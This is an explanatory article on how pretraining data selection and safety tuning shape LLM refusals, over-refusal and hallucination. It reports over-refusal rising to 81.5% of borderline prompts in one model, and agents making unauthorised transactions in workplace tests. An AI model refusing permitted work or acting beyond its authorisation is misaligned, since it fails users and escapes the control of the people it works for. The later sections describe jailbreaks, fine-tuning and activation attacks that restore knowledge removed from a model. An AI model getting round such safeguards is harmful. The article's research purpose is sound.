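# How training data curation and safety tuning shape refusals and reliability in large language models

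## How a language model is trained, and where refusals and errors come from

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do the software agents that companies build on the same models. Two sets of decisions by the developer affect whether a user gets an answer and whether that answer is true. Data curation means choosing, filtering, rewriting and weighting the text the model learns from. Safety tuning is later training that teaches the model which requests to decline, limit or answer with care.

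Commercial developers mostly describe this work in outline. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists its data sources as public web pages, datasets from third parties, some user conversations and material it generates itself, but gives no quantities. Fully open models allow a closer look because they come with their training data, code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters). One is Apertus, led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents every stage for two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Apertus is well behind the best commercial systems, but its sequence of stages is common.

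### Pretraining and mid-training

In pretraining, the model reads a huge body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all tokens xₜ in the data. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, style and many facts, because facts help with prediction. Factual errors also start in pretraining, because the formula has no term for truth. Training makes a misconception repeated on many web pages more probable, just as it does a widely repeated fact. Where the data hardly cover a subject, the model still produces a plausible continuation.

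Apertus 1.0, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, the team continued pretraining on text, images and audio, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the document it is given. If that document is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

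Mid-training comes at the end of pretraining and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data. In Apertus 1.5, where Xu and colleagues call it the cooldown, it uses about 400 billion tokens. Mathematics and code rise from 15% of the text-only data to 41%, while the share of general web text falls. The team also added roughly 3 billion tokens of instruction-style conversations, so this stage partly overlaps with the one that follows. When they repeated those conversations five times, benchmark scores rose but safety behaviour got worse, because the model overfitted the small set of refusals among them. Refusals can therefore begin to develop before the stage a developer would call safety tuning.

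Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, was trained in much the same way. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens that deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning. Both teams add a stage of training on long documents so that the model can handle longer inputs. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, these stages took about 47 days in total, and all the post-training took about nine.

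### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the assistant's side of example conversations. Apertus 1.5 used 3.7 million text conversations at this stage, mostly mathematics, code and multilingual chat. Only about 16,000, less than half a percent, were refusal-style safety examples. To make these, Xu and colleagues started from a public safety dataset, found both needless refusals and harmful answers in it, and had another organisation's open model rewrite the responses while a further model checked them. The refusals Apertus imitated at this stage were therefore largely written by another model.

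In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Apertus was trained with rewards based on whether a program found that the mathematical answer matched, the code passed its tests, or the reply obeyed a formatting constraint. The roughly 350,000 prompts also covered logic puzzles, tables, images and some legal exam questions. This training improved the model's reasoning and its ability to follow instructions.

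The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a close relative of reinforcement learning. DPO takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and shifts probability from the worse to the better. The 8B Apertus wrote 12 responses to each of about 243,000 prompts, a second model scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed the pair. Human raters can do the scoring instead, and Anthropic says it uses people's ratings alongside prepared examples and written principles. The 8B Apertus was then trained briefly on 8,354 safety prompts. A judge model commented on each response using a published charter of values, and training moved Apertus towards the response that the comment favoured.

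The team kept a checkpoint after every training stage, so we can see where the refusals arose. They tested the models on the hard portion of OR-Bench, which contains requests that resemble harmful ones but are meant to be harmless. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model refused 3.6% of them and the 70B model 2.9%. By the end of training, the rates were 81.5% and 67.6%. Most of the rise came with DPO, though the 70B model had already reached 24.7% after reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to safety. Xu and colleagues point out that some of the prompts do deserve a refusal, so the final rates overstate the mistakes. But the increase is far too large for those prompts to explain, and it did not come from the stage with the 16,000 refusal examples.

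### System prompts and safeguard classifiers

A finished product adds further layers around the model. One is the system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator (the company running the service) places before the user's first message. Apertus has a short default system prompt that gives the model's name and the kinds of input it accepts. A hospital might add a rule against discussing other patients.

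Such rules can change behaviour a lot without changing the weights. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) reports that a stricter confidentiality rule in the system prompt cut disclosures by Qwen3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model, from 66% to 21%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to describe its training, tests and safeguards, reports a similar result. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. In deliberately tricky workplace tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it.

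A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers. It can block them or send them elsewhere, regardless of what the main model would have written. For example, the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 pass some requests to a weaker model.

So a user who reads "I can't help with that" may be looking at any of these:

- **The tuned model.** Post-training made a refusal the likely response to this request.
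- **The system prompt.** The operator told the model not to deal with the subject.
- **A classifier.** It stopped the exchange, and the product displayed a stock message.

Only the tuned model's refusal is a product of its own training. A refusal that follows an operator's instruction depends on training in a weaker sense, since post-training is what makes models follow system prompts, but the operator wrote the rule and can delete it. Users can rarely tell from a refusal's wording which kind it is. Some cases are mixed. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more conservative with users whom OpenAI's systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. The model learned this behaviour in training, but the flag that triggers it comes from outside the model, so two people can send the same request and only one gets an answer.

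Test results depend on which of these layers are included. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on the model without the system-level safeguards, so those scores describe the tuned model, not exactly the product that customers use. An outsider who tests ChatGPT through its website measures all the layers at once. Someone who downloads Apertus and runs it with an empty system prompt and no classifier can attribute every refusal to the weights.

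### Refusal and abstention

A model refuses when it declines a request because of its content, and abstains when it declines to answer a factual question because it does not know the answer. "I won't explain how to make that" is a refusal, and "I'm not sure what year that was" is an abstention. The literature often uses one word for both. For example, Xu and colleagues count abstentions on factual questions in a row labelled "refusal".

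A model that refuses many requests can still give false answers to many factual questions. The finished 8B Apertus refuses four-fifths of the borderline OR-Bench prompts, but on short factual questions about real subjects it abstained only 13.3% of the time, answered correctly 15.2% of the time and gave a false answer 71.5% of the time. Its abstention rate also varies with the type of question. When asked about things that do not exist, it abstained in 87.1% of cases, up from 27.0% for its predecessor, while the rate of false answers about real things hardly changed. The Apertus team leaves open how to reduce these false answers without adding to over-refusal.

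### The measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a system declines. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines, where "harmless" means that the developer's own policy allows them. Neither rate is informative alone, since a system that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the 8B Apertus gave harmful help in response to plain requests only 1.3% of the time, which is an excellent result alone but not beside the 81.5%.

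For factual questions, the definitions here follow Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 difficult questions from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct, *i* the incorrect and *a* the abstentions. Then:

- **Accuracy** = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- **Abstention rate** = *a* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
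- **Hallucination rate** = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's responses, excluding correct answers, that assert something false.

In an invented example with 100 questions and no partly correct answers, Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

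| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 35% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% (30 of 40) | 22% (10 of 45) |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 33% (30 of 90) | 15% (10 of 65) |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 30 | 45 |

A is more accurate, but B is safer to rely on without checking. If B had guessed on the 35 questions it declined to answer and got five right, it would have matched A's accuracy, but its wrong answers would have risen from 10 to 40. This is why scoring rules that count only right answers reward guessing. Jackson and colleagues base their overall ranking on the score in the last row of the table because it subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one.

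Real models show a similar split between accuracy and hallucination rate. In a ranking of models from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

The hallucination rate can mislead unless it is reported alongside accuracy. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would score 100%, the worst possible figure, while one that abstained every time would score zero. The combined score can also mislead. A model that never answered would get 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test because most of them did so poorly.

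Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the statements that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into confidence bands, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If a model claims 90% confidence on a batch of answers and gets 60% of them right, the gap for that batch is 30 percentage points. Abstention is a cruder signal because it has a single cut-off between answering and not answering, and that cut-off changes with the instructions. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if it was confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. Without those instructions, the same models might well abstain less.

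Published hallucination rates can't always be compared directly, because their denominators differ. The 71.5% for Apertus is a share of all questions; under the formula above it becomes 84%. OpenAI instead reports the share of responses that contain any factual error, so a long answer with one mistake counts the same as a short answer that is entirely wrong. It measures this on conversations in which users had already flagged a mistake, and warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

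## How pretraining text is selected, and what selection does to a model's knowledge

Pretraining makes common statements more probable, so what a model knows depends on which texts its developers keep and how often they repeat them. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of it is duplicates, menus, adverts and spam. The steps for cleaning it are now fairly standard, and two open datasets from 2024 did a lot to make them so. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, came with tests of individual cleaning rules. DCLM, from a large academic group, provided 240 trillion uncleaned tokens and a recipe for filtering them. Olmo 3 follows the DCLM recipe with some changes, and Ettinger and colleagues report how much text most of the steps removed.

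### From web crawl to training mix

The Olmo team started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, which hold 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the readable text from each page's HTML, used simple rules to filter out most of the documents, and then removed duplicates.

| Step | What it removes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Spam and adult sites on blocklists | 0.9% of the crawl |
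| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% of the crawl |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% of the crawl |
| Internal repetition | Documents that repeat themselves | 12.5% of the crawl |
| Line cleaning | Documents with little left once phrases like "items in cart" are gone | 2.8% of the crawl |
| Language | Documents that a classifier does not recognise as English | 2.4% of the crawl |
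| Sentence rules | Documents with under five sentences, or many odd ones | 3.7% of the crawl |
| Exact copies | All but one copy of each document | 67% of remaining documents |
| Near-copies | All but the most recently crawled version | 23% of remaining documents |
| Repeated passages | Long strings of text that recur across documents | 14% of remaining text |

How much a filter removes depends on its place in the pipeline. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied DCLM's English filter alone to a sample of Common Crawl, and it kept 28.2% of the text. In the Olmo pipeline, the language filter came sixth and removed 2.4% of the documents, presumably because the earlier rules had already removed most foreign-language pages.

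Deduplication affects facts unevenly because it removes copied pages but keeps independently written ones. A fact that appeared on one page and a hundred copies of that page is left in the training data once, while a fact that a hundred people each wrote in their own words is still there a hundred times. Ettinger and colleagues regard a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but they gave up that signal so they could decide for themselves what to repeat.

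To do this, they sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 bands by the score of a quality classifier. They dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeated the best text up to seven times. The number of copies at quality percentile *x* (from 0 to 1) follows a curve:

*f*(*x*) = 0 for *x* < 0.4, and *f*(*x*) = *C*(*x* − 0.4)^*p* · e^(*λ*(*x* − 0.4)) for *x* ≥ 0.4

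For each topic, the team chose *C*, *p* and *λ* so that the area under the curve equalled the tokens wanted divided by the tokens available, and no band averaged more than seven copies. If a topic had 100 billion tokens and the mix needed 150 billion, the average would be 1.5 copies, with none of the worst text and several copies of the best. In trials with 1-billion-parameter models, this method beat a plain cut-off, which the previous generation, OLMo 2, had used. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's web text was the top 10% of a cleaned crawl by classifier score.

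In the end, 3.15 billion distinct web documents contributed to Olmo 3's pretraining, about one in 80 of those in the crawl.

The team also had to decide how much of each topic and source to use. They trained many tiny models, of 30 million parameters each, on different mixes and fitted a regression to predict benchmark performance from the mix. They then searched for the mix with the best predicted result, with no safeguard for subjects that no benchmark covers. The chosen web mix contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Compared with the natural distribution, it improved the average result across 54 tasks but made results on 13 of them slightly worse.

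Among the smaller sources, weighting raised mathematical web pages from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, so each page appeared about four and a half times on average during pretraining. It cut Wikipedia and Wikibooks from 3.7 billion tokens to 2.5 billion, leaving out about a third of that text. The Wikipedia snapshot dated from March 2023, almost two years before the newest web pages in the mix.

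Another step removes benchmark questions from the training data, since a model that has seen the answers will score higher than it should. The Olmo team's tool samples short word sequences from each document and looks for them in the benchmarks. If it finds a match, it checks the surrounding text and discards the document if the overlap is large enough. The team concentrated on the mid-training and long-document data because models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Some widely used datasets contained entire test or validation sets. Removing the overlaps lowered scores on DROP, a reading test, although some of the decline may come from losing legitimate practice examples. The model did better on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, without the leaked questions.

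### Filters for toxicity, privacy and consent

Other pipelines remove text for reasons besides quality. Apertus excludes personal information, toxic text, and pages from websites that opt out of AI crawling. Xu and colleagues also remove a site's pages from older crawls if it has since opted out. For version 1.0, *Apertus* (2025) reports a larger loss of tokens in English than in the multilingual data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens and a classifier that removes content the developer's policy prohibits. The policy therefore affects what the model learns before any safety tuning.

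Developers disagree about the crudest toxicity filter, a list of banned words. *FLUX* (2026) compares four versions of a web-text pipeline. Two of the simpler versions use this filter, but the final one does not.

Word lists used to filter pretraining text remove some groups' writing much more often than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated that the list used to filter C4, a web dataset, removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in White American English. Trained toxicity classifiers can do the same. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites several studies in which filters disproportionately flagged text by or about minorities as harmful. A model trained on the remaining text has fewer chances to learn those dialects,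 and probably fewer to learn what their speakers write about.

### What a quality classifier rewards

A quality classifier is usually a small, fast model that a developer trains to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages. It learns which words and phrases are typical of each, then scores every document in the crawl. Many pipelines use fastText, a program that does little more than add up evidence from words and short phrases, because anything slower would take too much compute on billions of documents.

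In these filters, "quality" means resemblance to the text the developer chose as good examples. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that Google's PaLM filter used Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages. For Olmo 3, the good examples were AI-written instruction data, answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and two sets of chatbot conversations. The Olmo 3 classifier therefore gives high scores to text that reads like a helpful explanation.

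Another method is to filter pages using a language model's ratings. The FineWeb team had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of roughly half a million pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings. They kept only the pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher, which reduced FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to a subset of about 1.3 trillion called FineWeb-Edu.

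Neither method checks whether a document is true, so a fluent explanation of a false theory can outscore an accurate but terse table of election results. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not track the factual reliability of news sources.

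Classifiers can also pick up irrelevant features. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier scored shorter texts higher because its examples of good text were short. The bias persisted after the researchers removed long documents from the good examples, and disappeared only when they also shortened the bad ones. They found that classifiers helped mainly by removing bad text, and that the text they kept was not especially similar to the good examples.

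Language filters can also exclude people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that language identification is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online. If the software doesn't recognise a dialect as English, an English-only pipeline discards the document before assessing its quality. Pipelines that start with one target language can also lose much of their text. The German pipeline in *From Data to Device* (2026) cut 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion.

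The Olmo 3 team avoided one of these problems by cutting the bottom 40% of each topic separately. With a single cut-off for the whole web, the classifier could have removed an entire subject because people write about it informally. But the mixing weights can still shrink a subject, and a topic as broad as "History and Geography" may lose its local history while keeping its overall size.

### What happens when researchers retrain on different filters

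Measuring a filter's effect properly requires training models with and without it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on data that differed in age, filtering and subject. Quality filtering improved results on most tasks even though it left less text to train on. Toxicity filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it, which matters for a model that must later judge whether a request is harmful. Models trained on old data did worse on newer material, and fine-tuning on recent examples did not fully correct this.

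*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) argues for keeping some toxic text in pretraining data. Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. More toxic text made the base model more toxic, but it also gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. This made the toxic behaviour easier to suppress afterwards by adjusting the model's activations. After this correction, models trained with a moderate amount of toxic text were less toxic than models trained only on clean text, and the correction reduced their general abilities less.

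We can learn about toxicity from these experiments, but little about refusals. A model that recognises abuse more clearly could be easier to train to refuse precisely, but Li and colleagues did not test that. Their models were also tiny by current standards.

Mohri and colleagues tested whether developers should filter at all. They took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, ranging from a light English filter to the full DCLM recipe, which left 2.1% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, for as long as training helped. The smallest models did best on filtered text. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually beat those trained on any of the filtered versions.

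This is partly because the filtered sets were so small. The full recipe left about 14 million tokens, and a model can train on the same text only so many times before it stops learning. But larger models also benefited from very bad text. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with all the words in random order, models with 330 million parameters performed better in most trials than they did without them. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to appear together, such as "France" and "Paris".

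The paper offers a simple mathematical account of why size matters. Suppose a linear model must learn several tasks whose inputs do not overlap, some useful and some junk. If the model has rank *r*, roughly the number of independent patterns it can hold, its lowest possible error is

Σ_(j>r) σⱼ² + noise

where σⱼ is the strength of the *j*-th strongest pattern in the data. A small model has to leave some patterns out, and strong junk patterns can crowd out weak useful ones. Once *r* is large enough to hold every pattern, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm. Real language models are far more complicated, but the experiments fit this account.

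Developers still have reason to filter at current scales. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of DCLM's 240 trillion tokens would beat a standard set of filtering rules only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. That estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Their main measure was how well a model predicts clean text, not how often it answers questions correctly.

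In a brief check of whether the unfiltered web is full of falsehoods, they searched it for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each one supported or contradicted the right answer. Most did neither. Among the rest, supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to one in astronomy, biology and medical genetics, and the search found no contradicting documents in world religions. For textbook facts, the bigger problem seems to be that few web pages state the answer. The balance could well be different for rumours, health fads and political claims.

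Removing a whole subject has a much clearer effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models performed on medicine as if they had been trained with a 7,000th of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size. This is compatible with the findings of Mohri and colleagues, because a bigger model can learn more from messy text about a subject but can't make up for missing text.

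### Repetition and rare facts

A language model is more likely to answer a factual question correctly if many of its pretraining documents contain the relevant fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to over 55% on questions with around 10,000. To check that frequency was the cause, they removed some of the relevant documents and retrained a smaller model, which did worse on the affected questions. Accuracy also rose with model size, but so slowly that the researchers judged scale alone an impractical way to learn rare facts.

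In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how the amount of knowledge a model stores depends on how often it sees each fact. They trained models on generated biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained and how often each fact appeared. Models stored around 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and around 1 bit after 100. They estimated that at 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the factual content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. For ordinary facts, the limit is therefore more likely to be the number of exposures than the size of the model.

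When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, in this case random biographies, the knowledge the model retained from the useful eighth after 100 exposures fell about twentyfold. More exposures recovered most of the loss. Putting the name of the source website at the start of each useful document did too, and the models learned on their own which source was worth remembering.

Mohri and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because junk data also hurt their smaller models. But the two papers measure different things. A large model trained on everything may get better at predicting text in general yet still fail to retain a fact that appears in only a few places. General measures such as loss can hide this difference, which matters for factual reliability.

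More recent work supports the link between rarity and error, though less directly. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that frequent facts crowd out rare ones. If the text says "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times more often than "Brand B shoes are blue", training mostly rewards the model for putting "red" after "shoes are", which the model can do while ignoring the brand. The model then answers "red" when asked about Brand B.

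Even so, the models often contained the facts. On PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects, the base version of Qwen3-8B answered 16.3% of questions correctly. Liu and colleagues found the right answer among the model's several most probable answers for 37.1% of questions. Doubling the model from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by only about three percentage points.

Liu and colleagues then trained the models further on the correct facts while lowering the probability of the popular wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose to 48.6%, compared with 38.5% after ordinary extra training. Llama 3 8B's rose from 23.7% to 50.2%, whereas ordinary extra training made it worse. Because this method trains on the facts directly, the results are little evidence of what a better selection of web text would achieve. Liu and colleagues also did not count how often each fact appears in the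 original training data, which is secret for most models. Their results for models of 4 to 14 billion parameters are consistent with Kandpal's, but they did not repeat the measurement at a larger scale.

Fully open models make such counts possible. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small base models that the Allen Institute (Ai2) released in November 2026 with all their training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can use them to trace when a model learns a particular fact and how many times that fact had appeared in its training data by then, but the largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters.

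Because training budgets are finite, giving one kind of text more weight leaves less room for another. Ettinger and colleagues tested this in mid-training. A mix weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning, with no question-and-answer or instruction data, scored 60.8 on mathematics and 65.9 on a group of tasks that includes trivia and reading comprehension. A mix weighted towards web text and questions scored 27.5 and 72.5. The final mix scored 57.3 and 73.1, keeping most of the first mix's advantage in mathematics and all of the second's on the other tasks.

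The finished base models show a similar pattern. At 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 scored 40.0 on a mathematics benchmark, up from its predecessor's 19.1, but its score on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* fell from 70.8 to 60.4. On Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, it fell from 37.4 to 32.6. The larger Olmo 3 model showed smaller declines. The lower weight given to encyclopedias and general web text may have contributed to the declines, but the two generations differ in too many other ways to tell from these scores.

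### Rewritten and synthetic text

If a model needs many exposures to learn a fact, another model can write more text that states it. There is good evidence that varying the wording helps. In an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on only one wording of each biography could recite it but mostly failed to answer questions about it, while models trained on several rewritten versions could answer them. Paraphrasing a page may therefore be more useful than repeating it.

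Synthetic text is already common in mid-training. It makes up about 58% of Olmo 3's mid-training mix, according to the Olmo team's labels. The team tested candidate datasets by briefly training a model on half synthetic and half web text, then comparing it with one trained on web text alone.

The results depended heavily on the type of rewriting. Nvidia's Nemotron collection includes web pages that a model rewrote as varied questions and answers, which raised scores on general knowledge and question answering by one to two points. The collection's other rewritten versions, including summaries and lists of extracted knowledge, did worse than natural text, so the team left them out. The team also used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. These raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 55.6 to 58.8, but the score on general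 question answering fell from 53.4 to 52.5. Some of the benefit probably came from practice with the exam format.

Gains in mathematics were much larger. Rewriting mathematical web pages with Qwen3 raised the trained model's GSM8K score by 27.4 points from its starting point. For some of the reasoning data, the team could also check every answer with a program and discard the wrong ones. Facts are harder to check this way. When a model turns a forum comment into a quiz question, the answer can be wrong because the comment was wrong or because the model changed its meaning. Training on several phrasings of that answer would then teach the error as effectively as a fact.

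## Removing dangerous text from pretraining data and adding examples of good conduct

Most pretraining filters remove text that is badly written, duplicated or abusive. Some developers also remove accurate, well-written text because they do not want a model to learn its contents. This is usually text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A model that refuses to answer a question about a weapon may still contain the answer. Safety tuning makes a refusal the likely response but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights. A user may extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safety tuning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copy or put a safeguard classifier in front of it. If the model never learned the answer, an attacker has to supply the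 knowledge as well as remove the refusal.

### "Deep Ignorance"

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this idea. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text, then on a 50-billion-token mid-training mix with more scientific papers and instructions. They used all the text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. EleutherAI's web summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, illustrates the aim with the example that a model without knowledge of how to make a bomb is little help in making one, even if it never refuses.

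The filter starts with a list of banned terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical vocabulary from 15,231 papers on threat-related biology, and the team kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of biology in general. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. In a mixed test set, this blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A second stage can correct some of the mistakes by re-examining the flagged documents with ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classification, which the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents.

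The "strong" filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The "weak" filter was identical in pretraining but added the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The two models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training. Even with both stages running on all the data, filtering took only 0.83% of the compute used for training.

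To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions serve as a proxy, covering knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the options together.

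| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology proxy, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden, and about ten points above chance when they were visible. General scores hardly changed, and the weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test. The weak filter also beat the strong one on the multiple-choice proxy despite removing less text, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

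Even the unfiltered model was not strong in biology. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and its final score was 53%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 72%. A model that learns more from each document might also learn more from the text a filter misses.

### Retraining and search tools

The team then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 threat-related papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was enough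 to undo circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on the proxy unchanged.

Directly altering the models' internal activity was a more successful attack. It noticeably raised multiple-choice scores, but not scores with the options hidden. The team suspects that the attack made the models better at guessing from the options without teaching them any biology.

The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so compute is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect suitable training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP project cost over $200,000, though it also covers other subjects. Their argument is plausible for secret or scattered knowledge, but weaker for anything an attacker can download as a folder of published papers.

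Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. Both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave the strongest defence overall. But no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The paper notes that someone with a search tool could read the source without any model. A capable model might still help that person understand it, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

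### Filters at commercial developers

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about CBRN weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy did best on test documents written by a model, but was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier did nearly as well. The team also had Claude double-check what the small classifier flagged. But a model pretrained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents used to compare the classifiers.

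With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same calculation, the "Deep Ignorance" filters reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice proxy by 42% to 50%, although the models and questions differ. Anthropic found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose at the chosen threshold. It did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the harmful knowledge.

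OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on the pretraining data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Halving the data reduces how often a fact appears in training, but a fact that appeared hundreds of times would still be there.

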